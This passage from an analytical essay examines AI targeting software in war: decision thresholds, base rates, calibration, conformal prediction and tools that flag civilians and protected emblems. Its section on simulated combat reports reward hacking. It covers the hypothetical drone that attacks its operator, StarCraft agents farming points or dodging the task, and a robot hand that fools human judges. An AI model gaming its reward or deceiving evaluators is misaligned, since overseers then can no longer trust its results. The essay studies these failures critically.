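Numbers do play a part, but a cut-off value only determines who has to approve a strike. If the cut-off is 20 expected deaths, a commander who expects 19 still has to judge whether that many would be excessive for the target, as the rule requires. The danger is that staff or software will treat a number below the cut-off as permission to strike. Even a commander who knows it isn't permission may come to see 15 expected deaths as few because the cut-off is 20.

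The limits reported in Gaza also rose with the target's rank. RUSI cites +972's figures of 15 to 20 civilians for a junior militant and more than 100 for a senior commander. Such a limit behaves like the weighted penalty with a high v, because exaggerating a target's importance raises the number of civilians the army may kill.

Using estimated deaths as a limit in an automated search can also favor strikes whose harm has been underestimated. Suppose 100 possible strikes would each kill 25 civilians on average, but errors in the data make the estimates vary between 15 and 35. Software that accepts every strike with an estimate of 20 or less will accept only strikes it has underestimated, and each of those would still kill 25 civilians on average. Software that searches more possible strikes will find more of these underestimates.

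This suggests that software could use an estimate of civilian deaths, with a margin for error, to block a strike or send it to a senior officer, but would never treat a low estimate as approval. A person would still have to judge the military advantage, the alternatives and whether the harm was excessive.

### Rewards in simulated combat

Some military AI learns by reinforcement, in which a program called an agent tries actions in a simulation, receives points for the results and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. The rule for awarding points, called the reward, is the agent's training objective. Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns points in a way its designers did not intend.

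The best-known military example is hypothetical. In May 2023, US Air Force Colonel Tucker Hamilton described a simulated drone at a London conference. The drone earned points for killing its targets. When the operator told it to spare some of them, it killed the operator, and in a later version it destroyed the communication tower that relayed the orders. Aviacionline's *USAF official denies that AI-controlled drone has turned against its human operator* reports that Hamilton then said he "misspoke" and had been describing a "thought experiment". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* reports that the Air Force denied running any such test.

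Actual experiments have produced less dramatic versions of the same failure. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that controlled troops in StarCraft II, a commercial war game, and earned points for damaging the enemy. Some enemy units had shields that recovered over time. The agents learned to stop attacking such a unit before it died, let the shield recover and damage it again, because a dead enemy yields no more points. In other experiments, agents that earned no points for damage learned to leave the area in which they controlled the troops. The game's own software then took over and fought the battle well, so the agents collected the reward without learning to fight.

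The US Army Research Laboratory has used the same game, as well as a military simulator called OpSim, to train an "artificial commander". Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021), in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, list the points:

| Event | StarCraft II | OpSim |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy unit destroyed | +10 | +1 |
| Own unit destroyed | −10 | −1 |
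| Enemy unit damaged | none listed | +0.5 |
| Own unit damaged | none listed | −0.5 |
| Movement | +10 for crossing a dry river bed, −10 for retreating across it | −0.01 per kilometre from the goal at every step |
| Harm to civilians | none listed | none listed |

The method worked when judged by its own score. In OpSim, the trained commander lost an average of 0.4 units per battle and destroyed 8.4 enemy units, while a commander that followed rules written by military experts lost about 4 and destroyed 5.4. But an early agent exploited a fault in a simulator to drive armoured vehicles across impassable ground. Goecks and colleagues warn that researchers often discover such exploits only by inspecting an agent's behaviour after training. They also found that agents would sacrifice their own units for a higher final score, and that a penalty for lost units was hard to balance against the other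 goals.

These were research prototypes, and the scenario may not have contained any civilians. If someone added a village to the map but left the points unchanged, the prototypes would earn no extra points for going around it or keeping the fighting out of its streets.

AI agents trained in simulation can break rules that human pilots follow by habit if designers leave those rules out. In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest between AI agents flying simulated F-16s. The winner, made by Heron Systems, then beat a human pilot 5–0. It flew straight at its opponents while firing, and sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. In training, human pilots have to stay 500 feet apart, partly because debris from a destroyed aircraft can wreck the one that shot it down. The simulation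 omitted this rule and a limit on firing angles, and both aircraft broke them "routinely", according to the programme's manager in Aviation Week's *DARPA*.

Whether this was a failure is debatable, because the limits are training rules that would not apply in real combat, and the human pilot said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take such shots. Lockheed Martin's agent, which came second, gives clearer evidence of how one term in the reward changes behaviour. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) explains that the agent switched between three separately trained styles of flying. One was rewarded for getting behind the opponent's tail and learned to pursue from there. The rewards for the other two ignored the angle to the tail, and they learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

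Designers can close a loophole in a reward once they have thought of it. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) gives its simulated aircraft the final reward only for a missile hit, and nothing for ramming the opponent. In a ground-combat simulation, *Localized Observation Abstraction Using Piecewise Linear Spatial Decay for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds an end-of-game bonus of 25 points, which discourages units from moving into enemy range on the last turn. Without the bonus, a unit could presumably take that risk because the game would end before the enemy could respond.

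A designer could protect simulated civilians in the same way, but the effect would depend on the scoring rules. If the agent lost 10 points for each civilian killed and gained 10 for each enemy, an attack that killed two enemies and one civilian would still earn 10 points. Ending the battle with no points after any civilian death would work more like a hard limit. If the simulator counted only the civilians that the agent's sensors had detected, the agent could improve its score by pointing its sensors away from civilians.

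None of these experiments measured the error rate of a system in use. Much of the known targeting software classifies images or ranks people rather than learning by trial and error in simulated battles. That may change, because the Department of War's leading projects include faster combat simulation and AI agents for battle management.

The problem remains when people judge the results. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was trained to grasp objects using the judgments of people watching through a single camera. The hand learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that helped the judges estimate depth. A military that retrained a targeting system on its analysts' approvals would likewise reward files that looked convincing in the time the analysts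 had, whether or not the targets were lawful.

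## Setting the threshold for naming a target

A trained model gives each person or object a score, and someone has to choose the threshold, which is the lowest score at which the system names a target. The same model can be used cautiously or recklessly depending on that choice. Suppose a model gives five vehicles scores of 0.97, 0.90, 0.72, 0.55 and 0.30. With a threshold of 0.95, the system names one of them as a target, and with a threshold of 0.5 it names four. An operator can switch between these thresholds in seconds without retraining the model.

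### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that an object is a real target, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a miss. If the system marks the object, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it leaves the object unmarked, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Marking is justified only if it has the lower expected cost:

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

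Collecting the terms that contain p gives:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false positive is 19 times as bad as a miss, the probability threshold for naming a target is 19/20, or 0.95. This rule appears in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, a 2001 paper by Charles Elkan, and engineers use it for more ordinary decisions. *From Data to Decision* (2025) applies it to faults in optical networks, where a missed fault is worse than a false alarm, so the threshold is below 0.5.

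The same formula shows what value judgement a given threshold implies:

| Threshold | Cost of one false positive, in missed targets | Civilians among 100 objects that score exactly the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1 |

*Misaligned by Design* (2025) points out that changing a weight built into training means retraining the model. A commander can change a threshold the same day, raising it after moving from open desert to a city or lowering it when short of targets.

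*Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) extends the rule to three choices: dismiss a case, send it to a person or accept it automatically. In its medical example, patients with a probability between 0.05 and 0.8 go to manual review. Suppose a military used the same formula and rated a false positive as 19 times as bad as a miss, and a review as a fifth as bad as a miss. Cases with a probability between 0.2 and about 0.99 would go to an analyst. But if a shortage of analysts made each review as bad as a miss, both cut-offs would move to 0.95 and analysts would review nothing. The formula also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes, which is far from true of a 20-second check.

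### Base rates

Suppose a system scores 1,000,000 people, of whom 2%, or 20,000, are fighters. At a loose threshold it has 90% recall and wrongly marks 1% of the civilians. At a stricter one it has 70% recall and wrongly marks 0.2%. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters marked, out of 20,000 | 18,000 | 14,000 |
| Civilians marked, out of 980,000 | 9,800 | 1,960 |
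| Precision | 65% | 88% |

The loose threshold wrongly lists only 1% of civilians, but civilians outnumber fighters 49 to 1, so they make up more than a third of the people on the list.

Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one adds 4,000 fighters and 7,840 civilians to the list. Only about a third of the added names belong to fighters, far below the list's overall precision of 65%. Under the threshold rule, that exchange makes sense only if wrongly marking a civilian is at most about half as bad as missing a fighter. Few commanders would openly make that judgment, and it is hard to see from the overall precision alone.

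In another district, where only 0.2% of the people are fighters, the system marks 1,400 fighters and 1,996 civilians at the strict threshold, and precision falls from 88% to 41%. Developers can correct for this. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), a classifier with accurate probabilities lets its users work out a new threshold when the base rate or the harm from each kind of error changes. A score that meant a 95% chance of being a fighter in the first district would mean about 65% in the second, provided that fighters behave the same way in both places and so do civilians. The correction requires a reasonable estimate of how many fighters live in the new district, which an army could make only if it already knew a good deal about them.

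### The demand for more targets

The strict threshold produces a list of 15,960 people. A force that attacked 250 targets a day, roughly the pace reported for Israel's air force early in the Gaza war, would exhaust the list in about nine weeks. It could then slow down, gather new intelligence or lower the threshold. Lowering the threshold is by far the quickest option, and officers who used Lavender reportedly did so when superiors demanded more targets. Once the list ran out, fighters would make up only 0.6% of the people not yet marked, so new names would be less reliable even if the threshold stayed the same.

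*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) explains the military case for loosening the threshold. Suppose a person who shows every feature on a system's list has a 99% probability of being a target, but only half of the real targets show every feature. A system that requires a full match misses half of the real targets. Lowering the requirement to a 90% match finds more of them but also marks more civilians.

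Wolf argues that choosing the threshold is one of the legal precautions in attack, so a commander must first measure the rate of false positives and then weigh the civilians spared against the targets lost. Under the law, commanders may consider military disadvantages when deciding which precautions are feasible. But a staff that lowers the threshold because the day's list is short, without measuring the effect on civilians, has skipped a step that Wolf's argument requires. A force could guard against this by writing the threshold into its orders and requiring a senior officer to sign for any change.

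### Why "reasonable certainty" has no number

The law gives no figure against which a lawyer could check a threshold of 0.95. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) recount in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that the delegates who drafted Additional Protocol I in the 1970s debated how much doubt should protect a person from attack and left the question open. Britain's military manual gives people the benefit of the doubt only in cases of "substantial doubt". US rules of engagement in Iraq required "reasonable certainty". In 2013 the White House set a standard of "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields. The White House standard was a policy, which a government can relax without changing the law, as the United States did in Somalia.

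The required certainty also depends on the situation. Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting* describes a sliding scale from clear and convincing evidence to something like proof beyond reasonable doubt. A soldier under fire can act with less certainty than headquarters staff who have plenty of intelligence and days to decide. On this view, the threshold for a target list compiled in advance should be high, because the staff could have taken longer.

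Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law, objects to any fixed threshold. In Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), he argues that an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable, and less when a mistake would harm more civilians. In the threshold rule, a more valuable target has a higher C_FN. Suppose that, compared with missing an ordinary fighter, a false positive is 19 times as bad and missing a senior commander is 20 times as bad. The threshold for the commander is then 19/39, or about 0.49, so the rule would permit an attack on someone who is slightly more likely to be a civilian than not.

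The arithmetic shows why a sliding standard needs a minimum, although Schmitt does not propose a formula like this. The legal scholar Adil Haque, whose work Schmitt and Schauss discuss, suggests a minimum that applies however valuable the target is. The attacker must reasonably believe that the person is a combatant, and the evidence for this must clearly outweigh the evidence against it.

Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, argues that AI will force armies to express acceptable doubt as a number, because software cannot apply a word like "reasonable". He gives 80% as an example threshold and 50% as the minimum, and accepts that thresholds may differ between situations. He is right that someone has to pick a number, but 50% is a very low minimum. Half of the people who scored exactly 50% would be civilians, which is hard to reconcile with a duty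 to presume that people are civilians.

The law does not demand certainty. Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, imagines a drone that recognises enemy armoured vehicles with 99% accuracy but mistakes one in ten school buses for them. In a town with five armoured vehicles and 50 school buses, it would probably attack all five vehicles and about five buses. In Articles of War's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), he proposes using the drone only at night, when the buses are empty, and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools. These limits reduce the number of buses it encounters and the harm if it hits one, without improving the classifier. They work only if testing has revealed that the drone mistakes buses for targets and the force knows where the schools are, which the force in Minab did not.

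### Calibration

The threshold rule requires p to be a real probability. A model is calibrated if, among all the objects it scores at 0.9, about 90% are targets. Many models' scores rank objects sensibly but are not probabilities. For instance, there is no public evidence that a Lavender rating of 80 meant an 80% chance that someone was a militant.

Developers check calibration by grouping held-out examples by score and counting how many in each group are real targets. If the scores are too high, developers can correct them with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before softmax turns them into percentages. The ambulance in the earlier example had raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, which gave a 94% probability that it was an armoured carrier. Dividing the raw scores by 2 reduces this to 74%, but the model still labels the ambulance an armoured carrier.

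Even a well-calibrated score is only right on average. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) stresses that calibration does not control the probability for each individual. Suppose a system gives 100 farmers and 100 police officers, all men, a score of 0.95, and 99 of the farmers and 91 of the police officers are fighters. The score is calibrated because 190 of the 200 men are fighters, but a force with a threshold of 0.95 should not mark the police officers, since only 91% of them are. In Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?* (2024), Arthur Holland Michel argues that operators need to know what an output is based on, such as whether the training data included any children holding sticks.

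Calibration fails under distribution shift because developers work out the correction from examples that resemble the training data. If 95% of the lorries that score 0.95 in a desert are military, perhaps only 60% of those with the same score would be military in a city full of delivery lorries, though the screen would still show 0.95. The Air Force's missile-recognition program failed in a similar way. To recalibrate, a force needs reliably labelled examples from the new place, which take time to collect, as images for retraining do.

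The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a fictional officer who receives a targeting recommendation with a confidence score of 0.94. The officer has 90 seconds to authorise the attack, and the legal adviser has 30 seconds to advise. Neither could establish in that time whether the score was accurate for that location and type of target.

### Tests with unfamiliar objects

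Militaries publish little about how their systems handle unfamiliar objects, but civilian researchers have run similar tests on public radar images. For *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network to tell apart 40 types of civilian vehicle. It was right 96.8% of the time on new images from the scenes it had trained on, but 22.8% of the time in new scenes, partly because it had learned the surroundings. In a separate test on familiar scenes, a network given images with the vehicle blanked out still named the right type 63.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

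Shaya then tested a gap in the reference library. The network was trained on images of 30 vehicle types taken from the same steep angle as the test images, but its training images of ten other types were all taken from an angle 45 degrees lower. It identified those ten correctly 9% of the time, compared with 22.4% when it had no steep-angle training images of any of the 40 types. Filling most of the library therefore made the network less accurate on the vehicles left out. It labeled 89.5% of their images as one of the 30 types it had been trained on from the steep angle. It seems to have learned that any steep-angle image shows one of those 30.

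Shaya calls these errors confident, although the published results count the names the network gave and do not measure its confidence in them. All the vehicles were civilian, so the test does not show how often a network would mistake a bus for a rocket launcher. But it suggests how an army with excellent images of enemy vehicles and patchy images of civilian ones could end up with a system that misidentifies civilian vehicles as military.

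*Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can detect an unfamiliar type of ship by being less certain about it. The models were trained on two of three ship types, and the third served as the unfamiliar type. The table gives the chance, in percent, that a method rated a randomly chosen unfamiliar ship as more uncertain than a familiar one. Random guessing would score 50. Each figure comes from the best of six models.

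| Image collection | Ship type left out | Low confidence | Disagreement between repeated runs | Distance from known types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUSARShip | Cargo | 63 | 52 | 60 |
| FUSARShip | Fishing | 42 | 49 | 66 |
| FUSARShip | Tanker | 43 | 50 | 88 |
| OpenSARShip | Cargo | 46 | 50 | 58 |
| OpenSARShip | Fishing | 75 | 52 | 83 |
| OpenSARShip | Tanker | 58 | 52 | 48 |

In three of the six cases, the models tended to be more confident about unfamiliar ships than familiar ones. Measuring the distance between a new image and the known types worked best overall, but its score for tankers was 88 in one collection and 48 in the other, and a navy could not have known in advance which result it would get.

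Raising the threshold helps less than expected because some unfamiliar things closely resemble familiar ones. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) describes a bird species classifier that accepted 16.3% of all unfamiliar birds as known species, but 44.2% of the unfamiliar birds it had classified with at least 90% confidence. A targeting system could make the same kind of error with an ambulance built on an army lorry's chassis.

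### Letting the system decline to answer

Developers can also let a classifier abstain from picking a class. Conformal prediction is a popular way to do this with a statistical guarantee. It returns a set of possible labels, and the developer chooses how often the set must contain the right one, say 90% of the time.

The method needs a batch of labelled examples that the model did not train on. For each example, the developer calculates an error score, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label. Suppose there are 99 examples and the 90th-lowest score is 0.7. For each new case, the system then includes in its output every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3.

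With a threshold of 0.3, a vehicle rated 55% tank, 40% lorry and 5% ambulance gets the label set "tank or lorry", and a person has to decide. If no label reaches 0.3, the set is empty. *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (2025) treats an empty set as a refusal to predict. But an ambulance rated 94% armoured carrier gets a set containing only that wrong label, so the operator gets no prompt to check it.

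The guarantee also applies only to all cases taken together, so failures can concentrate in a small group. Suppose the sets contain the right label for 874 of 950 ordinary vehicles and 26 of 50 ambulances. That makes 900 out of 1,000, the promised 90%, but the sets miss the right label for almost half of the ambulances. In a test where 10% of the images came from outside the familiar data, *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) found that standard methods reached 90% overall but fell short on the images where the model was least reliable. The paper's "audited" versions did better on those images without making the sets larger.

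Conformal prediction also has a problem when targets are rare. In the population of 1,000,000 people, a 95% guarantee allows 50,000 prediction sets to omit the correct label, which is more than twice the number of fighters. If most of those errors were civilians labelled only as fighters, the guarantee would hold but most people on the target list would be civilians. A commander needs to know the precision, meaning the share of people marked as fighters who are fighters, and ordinary conformal prediction does not guarantee any particular level of it.

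The guarantee also assumes that the labelled examples and the new cases come from the same distribution, as *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains. The guarantee can therefore fail in a new country or season, for the same reason calibration does.

Shaya proposes a cruder check that does not depend on the model's confidence. A radar's operators know the angle from which it took each image. Software can compare this angle with the closest angle in the library for each type of vehicle the object might be, and send the case to an analyst if the gap is large. This would catch the kind of gap in angles where the network in the experiment misidentified vehicles, but it would not help with a vehicle that is missing from the library. Shaya did not test how many errors the check would prevent.

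## Training systems to recognise civilians and protected objects

Developers can also train software to find reasons not to attack, such as a child walking towards the target or a red cross on a roof. This is probably the strongest case for using AI to reduce civilian harm, because such software proposes no targets. It can prevent a mistaken strike by detecting something the operator overlooked, but the operator should still make all the usual checks when it detects nothing.

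Recognising civilians and protected objects is simpler than choosing targets. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2023) contrasts a "MaxAI", which would judge when an attack is right, with a "MinAI", which would only recognise what nobody may attack. A MaxAI would have to assess proportionality, while a MinAI needs to recognise only a fairly short list of things, including protected symbols, protected places and people who are surrendering.

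### The CNA study

The idea draws on research by CNA, an American research organisation that has studied civilian harm for the US military since the Iraq war. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) used CNA's analyses of about 2,000 incidents from countries including Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. Devitt (2023) puts the number at over 2,000 and reports that CNA sorted the incidents into twelve pathways to harm, each a form of either misidentification or collateral harm.

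Forces misidentified some civilians because of how they looked or behaved. At checkpoints, for example, some drivers took soldiers' green warning lasers to mean "go", and the soldiers fired on them. In other cases a force had correct information about a real target but attached it to the wrong car or building. Most collateral harm was unexpected, either because the force did not know that civilians were there or because the weapon missed, damaged a neighbouring building or set off other explosives.

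From 2006 to 2008, US and allied forces in Afghanistan tried to reduce civilian harm, but the number of incidents kept rising. CNA found that in about half of the incidents the target itself was civilian, whereas the forces had assumed that they were hitting real targets and harming people nearby. More precise weapons do not protect civilians who are mistaken for the enemy. Commanders then changed their rules for air strikes and checkpoints, and civilian harm fell by 20% within a year. CNA had advised on those changes, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. But harm per operation also fell where CNA could measure it, so fewer operations alone do not explain the drop.

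None of this involved AI. Lewis and Ilachinski then looked for causes of harm that were specific enough for software to detect, and proposed four warnings to start with:

| Warning | Mistake it addresses | What the software would do |
|---|---|---|
| Transient civilians | Someone enters the area just before the strike | Search the surroundings for people and alert the operator |
| Change since the damage estimate | Civilians arrive after staff have estimated the likely harm | Compare the images used for the estimate with new ones, and mark changes such as extra cars |
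| Swapped vehicles | The operator tracks an enemy's car, then unknowingly switches to a civilian's | Detect that it is no longer the same car |
| Protected symbols | The crew overlooks a red cross or red crescent | Detect the symbol and alert the operator or commanders |

One of the leading causes of civilian harm in recent US operations was the presence of transient civilians, people passing through the target area. Drone operators often zoom in just before firing, which cuts anyone approaching out of the picture. Crews in Afghanistan learned to zoom out before deciding whether to fire. Software could keep checking the wider scene, but only if a second camera was still filming it.

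The second warning uses change detection, which might also have flagged the school in Minab, but it usually compares images taken days or weeks apart instead of years. It could partly correct a weakness in damage estimates, which rely on statistical models of where civilians normally are. War changes where civilians are, and CNA found that militaries do not adjust the models to match the results of real strikes. Comparing images would reveal extra cars beside a house but not a family hiding inside it.

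Lewis and Ilachinski did not build or test these tools, or estimate how many of the 2,000 incidents each would have prevented. They discussed one case, the Kabul drone strike of 2021, in which US forces mistook an aid worker for a suicide bomber and killed him and nine other people. They suggested that an alert about people in the courtyard might have led the crew to pause, and that a map of civilian sites might have shown that one of the man's stops that had seemed suspicious was at an aid organisation. Both suggestions are plausible but made with hindsight. The courtyard alert alone would not have shown that the driver was also a civilian.

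### Athena AI

Athena AI, from the Australian company of the same name, is the best-documented system of this kind. It flags non-combatants, protected symbols, and signs of surrender or injury to warn an operator that a person or object is protected from attack. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how its developers worked from difficult scenarios written by a former military lawyer. The developers produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework with ethicists and lawyers, and they review it every six months.

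That account describes the design process but gives no error rates, because testing was still under way. Stephen Bornstein, Athena AI's co-founder, later told Inside Unmanned Systems' *Eyes at the Edge* about an exercise run by Australian government scientists. Soldiers who direct air strikes chose targets while civilians and other protected people changed roles around them. He said those using Athena AI made "both faster and more lawful decisions". A company fact sheet, Athena AI (2023), also lists independent reviews by the government's human-factors scientists and Deakin University.

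No figures from these tests appear to be public. Bornstein did not say how many soldiers took part, how many civilians the software missed or how often it raised a false alarm, so "more lawful" could mean one fewer mistake or dozens fewer. Much of the writing on such tools comes from a small group of people with a stake in them. Bornstein co-wrote the 2022 account of Athena AI with Devitt and Scholz, whose research centre had helped to design it.

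*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labels like Athena AI's change what people do. Australian trainee officers watched filmed scenes and used a mouse to shoot or hold fire. In one series, a stranger came out of a cabin in civilian or military clothes, carrying a rifle or a camera. The screen showed a correct label, an incorrect label or no label, which made twelve combinations. In simple scenes like these, where the trainees trusted their own eyes, the labels did not significantly improve or worsen their decisions.

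The wrong labels did not noticeably mislead anyone, which is mildly reassuring about automation bias, but the correct labels did not noticeably help either. The researchers made the labels themselves, so the experiment did not measure how accurate Athena AI is. It also did not test the harder cases the software is meant for, such as a blurred figure on a drone's infrared video, where an operator has more reason to rely on the label.

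### Detecting emblems and nearby civilians

The red cross, red crescent and red crystal protect military medical services and relief workers in war, according to the ICRC's *Use of emblems*. Their distinctive shapes make them easier for software to learn than most signs of civilian status. Devitt and colleagues ran Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector, on video of a mobile military hospital. The detector drew boxes around tents and trucks, and smaller boxes around the red crosses on them. If a cross's box lies inside a tent's box, a simple rule can label the tent as marked.

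They published example images, but no test set or error rates. The images show that an ordinary detector can find a clear red cross, but not how often it would miss a faded one in dust or at long range. In related trials, software also picked out a person with a white flag and people with their hands up. Lewis and Ilachinski mention that Australia's armed forces ran field experiments "showing the utility" of recognising protected symbols, but give no results.

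Devitt and colleagues argue that emblem detection could have saved medical workers in Yemen, where the Saudi-led coalition bombed several hospitals by mistake. Those hospitals displayed a red crescent and had reported their locations. The hospital in Kunduz that US forces struck in 2015 had also reported its location. Emblem detection might not work with the infrared cameras many crews use, because they may not show a painted emblem. Hospitals could use emblems visible in infrared, which Additional Protocol I provides for.

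Palantir's Collateral Concern Check searches records for schools, hospitals and housing within a set distance of a proposed target, according to *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The search always includes the US military's No Strike List. Users choose the radius and any other data sources, so a search with a 100-metre radius would not report a clinic 150 metres away. A related application, which Palantir demonstrated in June 2025, can use AI to scan video, photographs and social media for signs of civilians. An analyst then confirms or rejects each detection. The magazine reports no test of how many civilians either tool finds.

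### Which errors to prefer

For software that detects civilians or emblems, a false positive only delays or cancels an attack, while a miss removes a protection. Developers should therefore accept more false positives in exchange for fewer misses, the opposite of what suits a target finder. By the threshold rule, a target finder needs 95% certainty if a false positive is 19 times as bad as a miss. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false positive, as it might be for an emblem, the detector should flag anything with more than a 5% chance of being one.

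A threshold this low produces many false alarms. Suppose a force plans 1,000 strikes, 20 of which would hit a protected site. (The numbers here and in the next two examples are invented.) The detector flags 19 of those 20, along with 98 of the other 980. About five in six of the 117 flags are false. If each flag takes ten minutes to check, it takes about 20 hours of staff time to avoid striking 19 protected sites.

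The greater danger is that people stop paying attention to the flags. Devitt describes how Uber made its self-driving test cars less sensitive because their alerts distracted the drivers. One of the cars then failed to recognise a pedestrian in Arizona and killed her while its driver was using a phone. A military whose staff complain about false alarms will face similar pressure to raise the threshold for flagging.

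Delay can also lead to deaths. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that strict rules once made the United States pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. He asked how many people had died as a result. Houston Cantwell, a former F-16 pilot, described a case where waiting did little harm. In 2010, he and his wingman held off bombing gunmen who were firing on a convoy from inside an Afghan town, because they feared for the people in nearby buildings. A gunship with more suitable weapons destroyed the firing positions 15 minutes later. A flag should therefore prompt a second look, and the time available for it depends on what the target is doing.

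Deptula sees little use for such tools in a war with China, where there could be tens of thousands of targets a day and senior commanders would be in deep bunkers far from civilians. The tools may add little to strikes on those bunkers, but automatic warnings could be more useful in such a war than in a slow campaign, because people would have little time to check each target.

### When the software detects nobody

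Devitt and colleagues call protective software a "safety net" that takes nothing away from what a person would do. In their scheme an attack goes ahead only if the operator and the machine both fail to recognise the protected object. This works well if the two make different mistakes and the operator stays as careful as before. Suppose a force comes across 100 protected sites and has software that misses 30% of them on average:

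| | Sites the operator misses | Sites both miss, and the force attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 10 | 10 |
| With software, unrelated mistakes | 10 | 3 |
| With software, but the same dust and darkness hide the sites from both | 10 | 8 |
| With software, but the operator relies on it and checks less | 40 | 12 |

In the last row, the software makes the outcome worse because the operator has treated its failure to flag a site as evidence that the site is not protected. Operators can easily make the same mistake with people. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a house contains civilians, and the software detects them 60% of the time when they are there. If it detects nobody, the chance that civilians are inside is still about 15% (0.12 divided by 0.82). If any civilians would be in a cellar where no camera can detect them, the chance stays at 30%, because the software would detect nobody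 whether or not they were there.

Forces must never treat a failure to detect civilians as proof that none are present. CNA confirmed cases in which forces had believed there were no civilians in an area of heavy fighting, but families were hiding in buildings there. A display could help by showing which areas the software searched and which it could not, such as the inside of a house, instead of marking the target "clear". Forces should also keep every check they made before they had the software.

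### The proposed emblem test

Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* (2026) points out that the Pentagon does not specifically require targeting software to recognise aid workers and has no standard for measuring whether it does. The article suggests that protected emblems are either missing from military training sets or treated as background. This is an inference, but it fits the way militaries collect images.

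The article proposes that the Pentagon's test office run pass/fail tests that software fails if it recommends a strike when a protected emblem is present. Before using a system, each regional commander would have to certify that testers had checked it against the region's aid groups and civilian conditions. The ICRC, possibly with the UN's humanitarian office, would set standards for the software and for shared training data. Congress would require the Pentagon to disclose when targeting software played a part in harming civilians, even if it only advised people.

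Shared data would ease the shortage of civilian examples, since no single army is likely to have thousands of pictures of marked clinics and ambulances from every region. But an enemy could tamper with the pictures or labels. Devitt and colleagues suggest protecting labels against tampering and barring developers from building on models trained on unverified data.

A test of whether software avoids recommending strikes on people and objects marked with protective emblems should also include lawful targets, because software that never recommended a strike would otherwise pass. The test should include torn flags and infrared video, since results from clean emblems in bright sunlight would prove little about how the software handles them. Testers would also need hundreds of emblem images, just as developers need hundreds of civilian examples to check a limit on false positives.

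Some fighters will paint a red cross on a tank even though the law forbids it. Devitt and colleagues argue that software can also recognise the tank's shape and check whether any medical vehicle is registered in the area. A hospital can lose its protection if fighters use it for attacks, so Lewis and Ilachinski want the software only to alert people to the emblem, without deciding whether the site is protected. The pass/fail test is compatible with this if a person can still order an attack after investigating. Misuse of emblems would then delay an attack, but would not make the enemy's tanks immune.

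### People and convoys without an emblem

Most people whom the law protects wear no emblem. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* that weapons will have to recognise many of them by their condition, such as being wounded or surrendering. Even a perfect emblem detector could have helped the children at Minab only if someone had marked their school.

Hinck and colleagues propose marking hospitals with a radar beacon that a weapon could detect at long range. The weapon would work out the beacon's position, look it up in a database of protected sites, send a radio query, and break off the attack once a tag at the hospital replied. If it could not reach the database, a person would decide. *A next generation protective emblem*, a journal version of the proposal, considers encryption and authentication to prevent misuse. These measures could make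 a beacon hard to forge, but they would not detect an enemy gun placed beside a real hospital.

Their suggestion for people is much less practical. Every portable weapon in the world would carry a radio tag, and anyone without a tag would count as protected. Manufacturers everywhere would have to cooperate, and all existing weapons would need tags. Soldiers would also have a strong reason to remove a tag that reveals their position to enemy weapons. Just Security considers proposals for a new emblem too technically demanding to be widely adopted soon, so it recommends testing the existing emblems first.

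Aid convoys can be hard to distinguish from military ones. According to Just Security, aid workers often travel in convoys and armoured vehicles, store supplies in guarded compounds, use a lot of communications equipment and talk regularly to armed groups to arrange safe passage. A model trained to find military movements could flag all of this. Many aid groups also use their own logos instead of a protected emblem. The World Central Kitchen convoy that Israel struck in April 2024 was visibly marked, but a test limited to the three protected emblems would not cover the charity's logo.

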